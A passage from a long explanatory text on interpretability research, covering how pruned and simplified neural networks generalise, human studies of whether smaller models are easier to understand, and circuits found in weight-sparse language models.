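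Someone worried about a model repeating private or copyrighted text would welcome that loss. The result shows that what a model remembers can change a lot while its benchmark score stays steady. It doesn't confirm Feldman's argument, because losing memorized text is different from losing the ability to handle a rare case. Which heads looked unnecessary also depended on the benchmark, and the researchers measured performance on the same benchmark they had used to choose the heads, so the scores don't show whether the removed heads were useful for something else.

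### When the simplified model meets new kinds of input

All these comparisons used test cases similar to the training data. A simplified model may match the original closely on such cases and still behave differently on others. Hooker and colleagues found a sign of this when they tested their networks on blurred, foggy and otherwise unusual photographs, where heavily pruned networks lost more accuracy than unpruned ones.

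*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) studied fidelity on new inputs, using small Transformers. The first task was to match brackets. In a sequence such as ( [ ] { } ), each closing bracket must be the same type as the last opening bracket not yet closed. The sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 levels deep. The researchers trained two-layer networks on 200,000 sequences and scored them on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

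The networks seemed to solve the task in two steps. The attention head in the first layer worked out how deeply nested each position was. The one in the second layer used this to find the right opening bracket. It did so by comparing lists of 32 numbers, one list for each position, and the researchers simplified this comparison in three ways:

- They reduced each list to the few combinations of numbers that captured most of the variation in 1,000 training sequences.
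- They sorted the lists into clusters and replaced each list with the center of its cluster, much as NeuroRule rounds the activity of a hidden unit.
- They made the head attend only to the position with the highest score, instead of spreading its attention over several.

Reducing the 32 numbers to four left nearly 100 percent of the predictions unchanged on test sequences whose patterns of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original network was still almost always right, but the simplified version often gave different answers. The clusters produced a similar gap. A researcher who trusted the simplified version would therefore have underestimated how well the original had learned the task.

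The errors suggest that the simplified network often preserved whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which stood out strongly in the lists of numbers, but blurred the exact depth, which was less distinct. As a result, it attended to brackets that were off by an even number of positions. On familiar patterns, whether the depth was odd or even was usually enough information.

Restricting attention to one position doesn't depend on any sample of data, and the simplified network matched the original well even on new patterns. The two diverged only on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75 percent of the time and the simplified network did slightly better. Replacing the original with the simplified network would have been an improvement, but someone who used it to predict where the original would fail would have been too optimistic.

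The second task was to predict the next character in computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer networks on Java functions, then tested them on Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same in the cases the original network got right.

Fidelity was consistently lower on the new languages. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. When the researchers reduced one head from 64 dimensions to 16, the prediction stayed the same for 75 percent of the characters in these names in Java and for as few as 61 percent in another language. This head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next, which requires precise information about position and context. The gap was smaller for spaces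 and common keywords, which depend more on the nearby text.

There was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. There was also no clear gap on a test with simple commands, in which the network had to use a familiar verb in new combinations. It is therefore hard to predict which changes in the input will expose a simplification. The 59-case check described earlier can't help with inputs of a new kind.

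Building the simplified model from more varied data might close some of the gaps. Friedman and colleagues doubt it would close all of them, because a feature can matter a great deal for unusual inputs and still account for little of the variation in the network's activity. Their networks were small, and they simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying several connected components at once could widen the gaps.

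## Whether people understand smaller models better

Mozer and Smolensky assumed that people understand a few rules more easily than many weights. Twelve years later, the computer scientist Michael Pazzani wrote that no study had yet shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, as Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) note in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. Researchers have since tested the idea on several thousand people, using rules, decision trees and short formulas.

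### What people can do with a model they understand

Suppose a model prices apartments in one New York neighborhood with this formula:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

This is the weighted sum of a single unit with two inputs. We can measure how comprehensible it is by what people are able to do with it:

- **Predict its output.** An apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet comes to $840,000.
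- **Say what would change the output.** A second bathroom would add $350,000.
- **Notice its mistakes.** A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet comes to $1,516,000, which is far too much, because extra bathrooms add little to a home for one or two people.
- **Judge when to rely on it.** The formula is useful for ordinary apartments and misleading for odd ones.

Predicting the price takes only the formula and some arithmetic, but noticing a mistake also takes knowledge of apartments. Someone can therefore calculate $1,516,000 correctly without seeing anything wrong with it.

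Fürnkranz and colleagues similarly distinguish between models that are comprehensible, meaning people make few mistakes when they apply them, justifiable, meaning they fit what people already know, and plausible, meaning people accept them. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is very easy to apply, but it conflicts with what we know about the weather.

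### Cutting eight weights to two

The apartment formula comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018). Their experiments come close to directly testing Mozer and Smolensky's premise, because they compare a weighted sum of two features with one of eight, which adds features such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. After rounding, both formulas gave the same price for all but one of the apartments in the experiments, so they differed mainly in size.

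The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One group saw the two-feature formula with its weights, and another saw the eight-feature formula with its weights. Two more groups each saw the prices from one of the formulas but not its weights, and a fifth group had no model. Everyone could see all eight features of each apartment.

After practicing on ten apartments, the participants with a model went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for.

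People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the price the model would predict. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even the groups that saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned that second comparison, but they found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices closer to the American average. Doing eight multiplications may be harder than guessing from the ten practice apartments.

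The smaller formula didn't help people decide when to rely on the model. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model's price than by adjusting it. But those who saw the two-feature formula stayed no closer to the model's price than those who saw only the output of the eight-feature formula.

### Why seeing the weights made mistakes harder to notice

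The last two apartments were meant to test whether participants would follow the model when its price was too high. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which the short formula priced at $1,190,000 although it had sold for $649,000. Participants without a model estimated its price better than those with one. For the other, the invented apartment with three bathrooms, participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who couldn't.

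Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The weights may have distracted people from the apartment's strange layout, or people may have stuck to the price they had just guessed the model would predict. Those who could see the weights had guessed a high price, while the others had guessed lower, apparently assuming that the model would allow for the layout.

Two further experiments helped separate these explanations. In one, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned there was a model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the other, 800 people never had to guess the price the model would predict. Those who saw the weights still corrected the model less than those who didn't, so sticking to an earlier guess can't be the whole explanation. When a message warned participants about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms,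 the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

This last experiment used only the two-feature formula, so even a model with three numbers can distract people from the case in front of them. The harm came from displaying the model rather than simplifying it, but simplifying it didn't clearly help people catch its mistakes either.

The researchers easily found the formula's weakness by looking at its weights. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, and they designed the traps around this. Similarly, the pneumonia researchers could see the weight for asthma. A short formula may help someone looking for a model's faults much more than someone using it to price twelve apartments. Mozer and Smolensky wanted skeleton networks for finding faults, which the participants in these experiments were not doing.

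### How far the reader has to go into a tree

Experiments with trees and rules also show that people can apply small models more easily. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested business students who were new to these formats. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model and decided whether two models were equivalent. With larger models, they gave more wrong answers, took longer and felt less confident, though the effect was weaker in parts of the study. The format also mattered, and students did best with decision tables.

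Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, gave 69 people questions about trees that sort animals into classes such as bird and fish. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves. Fifty-two of the participants completed the whole survey, including 19 data mining experts and 26 students.

| Task | Correct answers, everyone | Experts and students |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | students made three times as many errors |
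| Say which attributes would have to change to put the animal in another class | 87.7% | 96% and 83% |
| Check whether a statement agrees with the tree | 96.0% | about equal |
| Find the unusual property of a few animals in a class | 72.8% | 89% and 64% |

In the last task, students had to find an exception, such as birds that don't fly. The tree contained the answer, but they missed it more than a third of the time. Keeping exceptions in a model therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will notice them, and a separate list may work better.

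In a 2014 position paper, Alex Freitas criticized the use of size as the only measure of comprehensibility, which prompted Piltaver and colleagues to study what makes a decision tree easy to understand. They found that more leaves made the harder questions slower to answer, but that the depth of the answer in the tree mattered most. Someone who classifies a single animal follows one path and can ignore the other branches, however many there are.

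This makes exceptions less of a burden than the number of leaves suggests. In the 16-case example, the three-leaf tree for "A and B" takes 1.5 tests per case on average. The exact six-leaf tree takes about 2.4, so doubling the leaves adds only about 60 percent more tests, and none of the extra tests come up when A is on. If common cases stay near the top, rare exceptions can go lower down without slowing most readers. Someone who wants to learn the whole tree still has to read every leaf.

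When people judged each tree as a whole, they rated trees with more leaves as more difficult. Across 11 trees, the correlation between the number of leaves and the average difficulty rating was 0.97. Participants also compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means that both are equally easy to understand. On average, they favored trees with 4 leaves over trees with 10 by 1.92 points, real names over meaningless labels by 1.54, and drawings over plain text by 2.31. Pruning can reduce the number of units in a network, but it doesn't name the units that remain.

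### New concepts take longer to read than extra lines

If we measure difficulty by counting rules or conditions, we assume that each one is equally hard to understand. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested whether this is true with rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, which nobody could already know about. A rule might specify which foods suit an alien that is calm, or one that is nodding when the weather is sunny.

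They ran six experiments and recruited 150 people for each. After excluding mainly those who failed the practice questions, they kept 52 to 70 per experiment, so the results describe people who could already follow such rules fairly well. The participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference. The table shows the estimated number of seconds that each change to the rules added to a correct answer:

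| Change to the rules | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining the concepts separately and using their names | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of the same conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A new concept was a combination of conditions that the rules used more than once. Each new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. New concepts and separate definitions had significant effects with both food and medicine, while lines and items each had a significant effect with only one of the two. Repeating conditions had no significant effect.

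People were faster when each line spelled out its conditions than when it used a name defined elsewhere. Lage and colleagues had expected separate definitions to help, because they make each line shorter. But people then had to look in two places, and they couldn't understand the name until they had read its definition.

A hidden unit is a new concept of this kind, so the result supports the last step in NeuroRule, which replaces hidden units with conditions on the inputs. The result may not apply to concepts readers already know, such as the biological terms in Towell and Shavlik's rules. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recognizable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

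None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably spent more time on difficult rules instead of making more mistakes. The type of question made a larger difference. In all six experiments, people took longer to say whether a change would alter a recommendation than to predict one, and they generally made more mistakes. Someone who can easily predict recommendations may therefore still struggle with questions about changes.

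### Longer rules can be more convincing

A short description can be hard to use. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, who imagined directions to take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways and streets named after presidents. These directions might be shorter than a list of turns, but few drivers would prefer them.

A short rule can also leave out what a person wants to know. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to tell elephants from other animals, but it leaves out that they are large, gray and heavy, with tusks and big ears. Pruning tends to produce rules like this because it removes any input that the network doesn't need for the right answer. For example, someone who wanted to know what eastbound trains are usually like would learn less from Mozer and Smolensky's two-feature skeletons than from the data.

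Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find shorter rules more plausible. They used 158 pairs of rules about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, films and poisonous mushrooms, usually pairing a short rule with a longer one that covered about as many cases. On the mushroom data, for example, one program learned the rule that a mushroom with a foul smell is poisonous, which covered 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. Another program learned a rule with five conditions, including a white veil and closely spaced gills, which covered 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones.

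In five experiments, 390 people from the United States, Britain and Canada made 2,958 judgments about rules like these. When comparing short rules with longer ones, they showed no general preference for the short ones, and in two of the four subject areas they weakly preferred the longer ones.

The participants did not have to apply the rules, and the researchers had chosen topics on which most people couldn't tell whether a rule was correct. The result is therefore about what convinces people, and it doesn't conflict with the finding that short rules are easier to use. An explanation can also be too convincing. Lage and colleagues cite a study of medical decision aids in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this overreliance but lowered trust.

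Incomplete explanations may also give people a false picture of how a system works. In another study that Lage and colleagues cite, people needed complete explanations to form an accurate idea of a recommendation system. Rules that are right in only 95 percent of cases carry the same risk because they are deliberately incomplete.

### Pruning didn't make the units of an image network clearer

The experiments with people used models that were already small. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) asked whether pruning makes a large network easier to interpret. They considered that it might remove clutter and leave simpler units, force the remaining weights to do several jobs at once and make the units more confusing, or make no difference.

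They examined the 2,048 units in the last group of layers of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each unit scans the whole image and responds more strongly in some places than in others. For every unit, a program marked the places where the unit's activity was in the top 0.5 percent, then compared them with areas that people had labeled as a color, a texture, an object or a scene. The score was their overlap divided by the total area they covered together, and a score above 0.05 counted as a match.

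The threshold for counting a unit as a detector is low. Suppose a unit's strongest activity covers 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 2,000, and the two overlap on 200. The score is 200 / 2,800, or about 0.07, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though 80 percent of its strongest activity is outside the dogs.

Frankle and Bau repeatedly removed 20 percent of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. In all three networks, the number of units that matched a concept stayed about the same until only 16.8 percent of the weights were left. Below that, both the number of matches and the network's accuracy began to fall. Pruning therefore removed most of the weights without making the units easier or harder to understand.

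The measure can detect other differences between networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), who introduced it in *Network Dissection*, found that the training technique can significantly affect the result. But the measure records only which parts of an image activate a unit, not how the unit calculates its response. A unit with a sixth of its original connections might be much easier to trace, and the score would not show it. Frankle and Bau also removed only connections, so removing whole units might give a different result.

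The concept a unit matched after pruning also did not reliably indicate what it had matched before. After pruning removed 89 percent of the weights, nearly 80 percent of the units that had matched a concept still matched one, and about 70 percent of those matched the same concept as before, so only about 56 percent of the original matches survived unchanged. Retraining from an early stage probably contributed, because it let the units learn something new.

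In the experiments with people, small size helped when models had two weights instead of eight, or four leaves instead of ten. At that scale, both beginners and experts can apply a smaller model more easily, and people who study its weights can find faults in it. Cutting ResNet-50 to a sixth of its roughly 25 million weights still leaves about 4 million, too many for either benefit unless someone can isolate a part small enough to read.

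## Small circuits in sparse language models

A circuit is a part of a network that can carry out one task on its own. A language model with billions of weights is too large to read as a whole, but its circuit for a single task might be small enough. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI with nearly all their weights at zero, then pruned them to find the circuits for 20 simple tasks. The clearest of these circuits are about as small as the networks Mozer and Smolensky studied in 1988.

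### What a language model computes

A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. In a Transformer, each token in the text has a list of numbers, and each place in the list is called a channel. The model's layers read from these lists and add to them. The final list for the last token determines the probabilities.

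Some layers consist of ordinary hidden units, usually called neurons in language model research, which work on one token at a time. Other layers consist of attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head calculates a query for the current token and a key for every token so far. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each token also has a value, and the head's output is the weighted average of these values, so tokens with higher scores count for more.

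In a dense model, nearly all the weights are nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains that each unit connects to thousands of others and that most units seem to perform many distinct functions. One suspected cause is superposition. If a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, it can spread each concept over several units and use each unit for several concepts. Someone studying a single unit then sees a mixture of unrelated concepts.

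### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on Python code written by larger OpenAI models. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share of weights they kept started at 100 percent and usually fell steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

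Mozer and Smolensky warned against choosing what to remove by size, but here a removed weight can return. The program still calculates how every zero weight should change, and it restores a weight if a single change is enough to put it back among the largest. The remaining weights also have the rest of training to adapt. Since each unit has only a few connections, the model can't easily spread a concept over many units.

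The models have one dense part, a table of how likely each token is to follow each other token, so the sparse weights don't have to store these pairs. The table is large, but its meaning is obvious.

### Finding circuits with learned masks

In each of the 20 tasks, the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, it must close a string (quoted text) with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must choose between `.add` and `+=`, depending on whether an earlier line defined a variable as a set or a string.

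To find the circuit for a task, the program leaves the model's weights as they are and learns which nodes to keep. A node is a hidden unit, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a token's list. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give each node a mask, which is a switch controlled by an adjustable number between −1 and 1. The node stays on if the number is positive.
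2. Run the task through the model. Any node whose mask is off stays at its average activity over the training text, whatever the input.
3. Adjust the masks to reduce the loss on the task plus a small charge for each node that is still on. With a charge of 0.0001 per node, it pays to remove a node if the loss rises by less than 0.0001.
4. Change the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15.

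A tiny change in a switch's number usually doesn't flip the switch, so the switch has no useful slope. The third step therefore uses the slope of a smooth curve that resembles the switch. These masks are a trained version of Mozer and Smolensky's coefficient alpha. Gao and colleagues also tried ranking nodes by a slope-based score, but the learned masks gave much smaller circuits at every target loss. Learned masks are sensitive to their settings, so the researchers made 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

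Freezing a node at its average activity is called mean ablation. Suppose a node's activity is always close to 0.8, and it feeds a second node through a weight of 2. Setting the first node to zero would lower the second node's sum by about 1.6 for every input, even though the first node carries almost no information about the input. Freezing it at 0.8 would barely change the sum.

The loss on one case is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. An average loss of 0.15 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is e^−0.15, or about 0.86. A model that gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

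Circuits that meet this target can differ in accuracy. A circuit that gives the right answer a probability of 0.86 every time meets the target and is always right. A circuit that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 in 95 of 100 cases and just over 0.06 in the other five also meets the target, but it is right only 95 percent of the time.

### Two losses, and what they buy

The method reduces performance at two stages. Training with few nonzero weights makes the whole model worse at predicting code than a dense model of the same size. Pruning may then make each circuit slightly worse at its task than the model it came from.

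Only the loss from pruning matches the exchange that Mozer and Smolensky proposed, because the better, unpruned network still exists. Sparse training accepts a loss to produce a different network, and even a complete account of how that network works might not apply to the dense models that people use.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same loss on ordinary code. After pruning, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given loss on the tasks. The two models were about equally capable, but the sparse model needs far more computation to reach that level.

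For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights improved both. A wider model has more possible positions for its nonzero weights and fewer of them per unit. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were sufficient and necessary. A circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task when everything outside the circuit is frozen, which the target loss guarantees. It is necessary if freezing only the circuit ruins performance. A sufficient circuit may not be necessary, because the model might have another mechanism for the same task. Freezing the circuits severely damaged performance, even though they made up a tiny fraction of the model's nodes.

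### How a model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A string in a function call opens with a single token, either `("` or `('`.

In the first layer, two hidden units respond to quotation marks. One detects quotes and is positive for both single and double marks. The other indicates the type and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit as its key and the second as its value. The last token always has the same positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark, however many tokens have come since, and copies its type. The model predicts a double closing mark if the copied value is positive and a single one if it is negative.

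The circuit follows a short rule, "close the string with the mark that opened it", and each part has a clear function. The two units and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The others may serve different purposes.

Gao and colleagues tested one part of the description on ordinary code as well as on the task. When they held the head's query constant, as the description implies, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token. Removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147. The constant query therefore preserves roughly four fifths of the head's contribution on ordinary code, and the description doesn't account for the rest.

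### How a model counts brackets, and when it fails

The second circuit decides whether to close a Python list with `]` or `]]`. A flat list, such as `[1, 2, 3]`, needs one bracket at the end, and a list inside another list needs two. The researchers simplified this circuit by hand to 7 nodes and 4 connections.

Some channels detect open brackets. An attention head then averages their signal over all tokens so far by attending to each token equally. The model uses this average to measure how deeply the list is nested. A second head predicts `]]` if the average exceeds a threshold.

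An average is a risky way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. The following table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.075 to show what can go wrong:

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` (wrong) | `]` |
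| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) | `]]` |

Gao and colleagues predicted two failures from the circuit and then found them in the model. A comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with `]]`, and long nested lists made it output `]`. The failure on long lists occurred in the full model before pruning and in dense models of similar capability.

The model does well on lists like those in the original task, so a high score there would not have revealed either weakness. The researchers found both by using the circuit to choose new inputs. The circuit therefore described the original model correctly on inputs unlike those used to build it, which some simplified models fail to do. The dense models' failure is weaker evidence about how they count brackets, because a different mechanism could also fail on long lists.

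The figure of 7 nodes understates how much of the model is involved. Gao and colleagues left out 11 attention channels and 48 hidden units that they considered redundant, and rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate. To check that this was reasonable, they replaced one omitted node, which mostly repeats the nesting signal, with a scaled copy of that signal. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per token, while removing the node raised it by 0.004. But the omitted parts have 1,217 connections, in addition to the 283 that link the main parts to the rest of the model.

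A third circuit tracks whether a variable named `current` is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its value. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that place and copies the type from there. Gao and colleagues only partly explain this circuit. They chose all three circuits because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day to interpret.

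### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar capability. Modern chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues think sparse models can become more efficient but expect them never to match dense models, so they don't propose training the most capable models this way. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

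In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the expense "a terrible cost" and lists the need to train a new model as a drawback, but he accepts the expense because the circuits are so clean. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say the gain in readability could be substantial and name unstable training and poor scalability as the main limitations.

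Gao and colleagues tried to make a sparse model useful for studying an existing dense one by training the two with "bridges" between them. At each layer, one bridge translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and another translates it back. Training rewards accurate translation and also good predictions when text passes through some layers of one model and then the remaining layers of the other.

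They then changed one channel in the sparse model, so that an opening double quote looked like a single quote, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, a similar change made the dense model more likely to end a line with a colon, but the effect was weaker. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same things, but don't show that they use the same circuits.

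### A small circuit can misdescribe the model

Pruning leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the resulting circuit may still misrepresent what the model does. Freezing hundreds of nodes changes the inputs to the remaining nodes, which may then behave differently. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with smaller models trained on simple stories and found several cases of this.

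The replication mostly succeeded. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, and on the third the advantage was smaller and didn't hold for every sparse model. Drori then tested the pruning program on a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", the right answer was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. No model would learn this from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, meaning an average probability of about 0.95 on the right answer. A sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he" as the answers, needed about 10 nodes.

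Pruning also changed how parts of the model worked. In one original model, an attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the words. It still worked because only names had strong values. One hidden unit was positive for male names before pruning and negative for female names afterwards.

The clearest test used sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name's gender. In every sentence that Drori used for pruning, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different pronouns when both names have the same gender.

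When both names had the same gender, the original model was right on 81 percent of sentences, so it can't have relied on the second name alone. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times from different starting points, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the wrong rule and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on these same-gender sentences. Mozer and Smolensky's train networks also differed from run to run, with some keeping one pair of features and some the other, but here the original model's behavior shows which rule is wrong.

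Drori concludes that the problem is the pruning method and that the results aren't evidence against sparse training itself. Part of the problem may be that Drori set removed nodes to zero. This produced smaller circuits than mean ablation, which left about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task but may have been more faithful to the model. Choosing a method because it produces smaller circuits can therefore make the explanation less faithful.

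One reply to the post explains that a misleading circuit can arise because a large network contains many nodes whose effects cancel out, and a program that chooses which ones to remove can create almost any result. The reply proposes a stricter test in which a second program searches for the nodes outside the circuit whose removal does the most damage. A circuit that really performs the task should still work without them.

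Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests either. In one such test, setting any node outside the circuit to any value it takes on ordinary text should not affect the task. Mean ablation, which holds those nodes at their averages, is a much easier test to pass. Barez and colleagues write that it confirms the circuits are necessary and sufficient, but the tests of necessity and sufficiency use only sentences or code from the task. The bracket circuit has stronger support because it led to correct predictions of the full model's behavior on other inputs.

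The same difficulty affects methods that replace part of a model with more readable components. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines one such replacement in a small logical network whose workings are fully known. The replacement could turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of single steps, which gave the same answers but hid how the network had reached them.

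### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit describes what a few weights do on one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* whether a single weight has a simple description that holds across all kinds of text.

Their program sets one weight to zero and records the passages where the model's predictions change most. A separate language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 short tests of when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To score a test, the program restores the weight only where the test is true, then only where it is false.

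Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 100 units. If restoring it only where the test is true lowers the loss by 90, and restoring it only where the test is false lowers the loss by 10, the test accounts for most of the weight's effect. A test passes if restoring the weight where the test is true reverses at least 75 percent of the increase in loss, and restoring it where the test is false reverses at most 25 percent. The test must also be true in no more than half of all places in the text, because otherwise a test that is always true would pass.

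The strictest figures count only weights whose descriptions reliably passed on ten new samples of text:

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because both were trained on the same stories. The share was about six times higher in the sparse model. The gap between Gao and colleagues' model and Pythia is harder to interpret because the first was trained on Python and the second on general text.

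Descriptions of single weights can also be more precise than descriptions of units. One unit in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, but its nine incoming weights have separate roles. Some matter for one-digit numbers and others for numbers with two or three digits.

Sparse training makes many more weights readable, but even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Some of these weights may have a description that the tests couldn't express, because each test could use only nearby words and symbols. The percentages also depend on which language model writes the descriptions, although sparse models scored higher with all four that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried. The descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

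### Keeping the original model's performance

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to make only part of an existing model sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this for attention in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. In an ordinary model, each attention head can take a little information from every earlier token. They added a gate to each of these links and continued training the model, minimizing the number of open gates while holding the loss near a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates rises while the loss is below the limit and falls while it is above, which automatically adjusts the tradeoff between performance and simplicity.

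For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the loss limit was 3.50, compared with an original loss of 3.48, so the average probability of the right next token fell from about 3.1 to 3.0 percent. The model then used only 0.22 percent of its attention links, far fewer than one per token in each head. For OLMo, with 7 billion weights, the loss limit was 2.29, compared with an original loss of 2.25, and 0.44 percent of the links remained.

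On the tasks Draye and colleagues examined, circuits in the sparse models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections to account for 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models lost little performance, and the larger one had far more weights than any model Gao and colleagues could keep readable. But the method clarifies only how information moves between tokens. The hidden units keep all their connections and may be as hard to read as before.

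Other researchers leave the model unchanged and look for better ways to find circuits in it. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues learn masks for connections instead of nodes. A task may use only a few of a node's many connections, as in the string circuit, so masking connections can describe the circuit more exactly. Gao and colleagues consider this the ideal but masked nodes because the computation is simpler. Barez and colleagues report that learned masks usually find sparser circuits than methods that test or score each part separately, but that the results depend partly on chance and on the training settings, which fits Drori's findings.

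Dense models may also be easier to analyze than researchers had assumed. Many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, cite Smolensky's 1986 observation that concepts need not line up with individual units, but found that ordinary hidden units give circuits as sparse as autoencoder features do. If this holds, researchers can get fairly small circuits without giving up any capability. A circuit with few units can still be hard to understand, however, if each unit serves several functions.

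### Rules for attention features

Circuits are diagrams, and readers still have to put them into words. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted written rules from the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features that go into and come out of each head, then looked for three kinds of rule:

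- **A pattern that promotes an output.** If the text mentions a Canadian city and later has the word "speaks", "English" becomes more likely.
- **A pattern that suppresses an output.** If the city is Montreal, "English" becomes less likely.
- **A comparison of counts.** The output depends on whether one pattern occurs more often than another.

The example about Canadian cities is a general rule with an exception, like Mozer and Smolensky's example with 16 cases. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading passages where it is strongly active. This method can reveal the rule but easily misses the exception, because the feature is weak or inactive in passages about Montreal. Friedman and colleagues found suppressing patterns for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer.

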